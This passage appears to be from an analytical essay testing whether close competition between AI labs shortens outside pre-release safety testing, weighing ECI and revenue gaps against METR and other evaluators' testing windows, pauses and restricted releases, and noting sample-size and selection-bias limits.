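On the ECI, three of the four events contradict the prediction. The fourth is borderline because Lee reported a two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which is exactly the threshold. Ramp's index also counts against the prediction in June and August. Measured by revenue, the first two events are consistent with the prediction, because Anthropic was well ahead by then and a theory about close rivals doesn't predict that either company would cut corners in that situation. OpenAI's pause is still hard to reconcile with theories in which the laggard takes the risks, because OpenAI was behind in revenue at the time.

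The September pause is weaker evidence than it looks. Because it followed an incident, it shows that a close rival didn't stop OpenAI from reacting to a known failure, but not how much OpenAI would give up to prevent one. The pause also delayed progress very little. Even at 25 ECI points a year, a lab that stopped all progress for two weeks would lose about one point, less than the measurement error in the scores, and OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because it was three times as long, was announced before release, and was meant to improve the company's systems for detecting misuse.

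A restricted release only partly hurts the lab, which can keep selling the model to large customers and may lack the computing power to serve everybody anyway.

### What ten windows can show

The record, excluding GPT-5.6, has ten windows from two companies and three testers. For most releases, it covers only one of several outside tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also lists evaluations by the security lab Irregular, AISI, Apollo and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio's eight-day window is in the table because its dates were published, and it may be the longest or the shortest of the five.

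Developers strongly influence which windows become public. Outside testing before release is usually voluntary for them, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

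A lab that skips outside testing in order to launch quickly has no testing window to report, so it drops out of the record, which could hide the effect researchers are looking for. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with a developer. None of the 12 covers a model from Google or xAI. The paper also lists no reports between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, a period that includes the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. METR was still examining Anthropic's work during that period, but the first version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report that METR (2026) reviewed was dated 11 February, six days after the model's release.

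The sample is also too small for a statistical test to be much use. Only two of the ten releases were close on the ECI when testing began, and one of them had the longest window. If closeness had no effect, those two would have the two shortest windows by chance in 1 out of 45 cases, so only that result would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

If public ECI scores are the right measure of closeness, these cases can refute a strict version of the theory, that labs always cut testing when a rival is level with them. They can't show whether closeness shortens testing on average.

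The best argument for the prediction starts with GPT-4. OpenAI recruited testers about seven months before release, and it led Google by about 200 Arena points in early 2023. Once rivals had caught up, most outside testers got about a week. The comparison based on the model under test also supports the prediction. Four OpenAI models were more than two points ahead of the best public rival when testing began, and their median testing window was 11.5 days, compared with 7 days for the other five models with scores. A lab with a clear lead does seem to have tested for longer. But all four of those models were OpenAI's, and the two with the largest leads, o1-preview and GPT-5.5, had the shortest windows of the four.

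The long-term comparison also has a timing problem. The big drop in testing time had already happened by September 2024, when METR had six days with o1-preview. Raman and colleagues found that the top of Arena grew more crowded from then on. Testing windows didn't shorten steadily over that period, however. They rose to three weeks for GPT-5 and then fell again.

The best argument against the prediction is that the clearest acts of caution came when the public scores were closest. OpenAI started its longest METR test the day after xAI matched its score. It limited GPT-5.6 when Anthropic was 0.3 points behind, and paused some training in August when the gap was still around a point. Anthropic held back a model in November while the two were tied. These cases are stronger evidence than the medians because the dates are clear and the companies gave something up. They would be much weaker evidence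 if internal records showed that each company believed it was comfortably ahead at the time.
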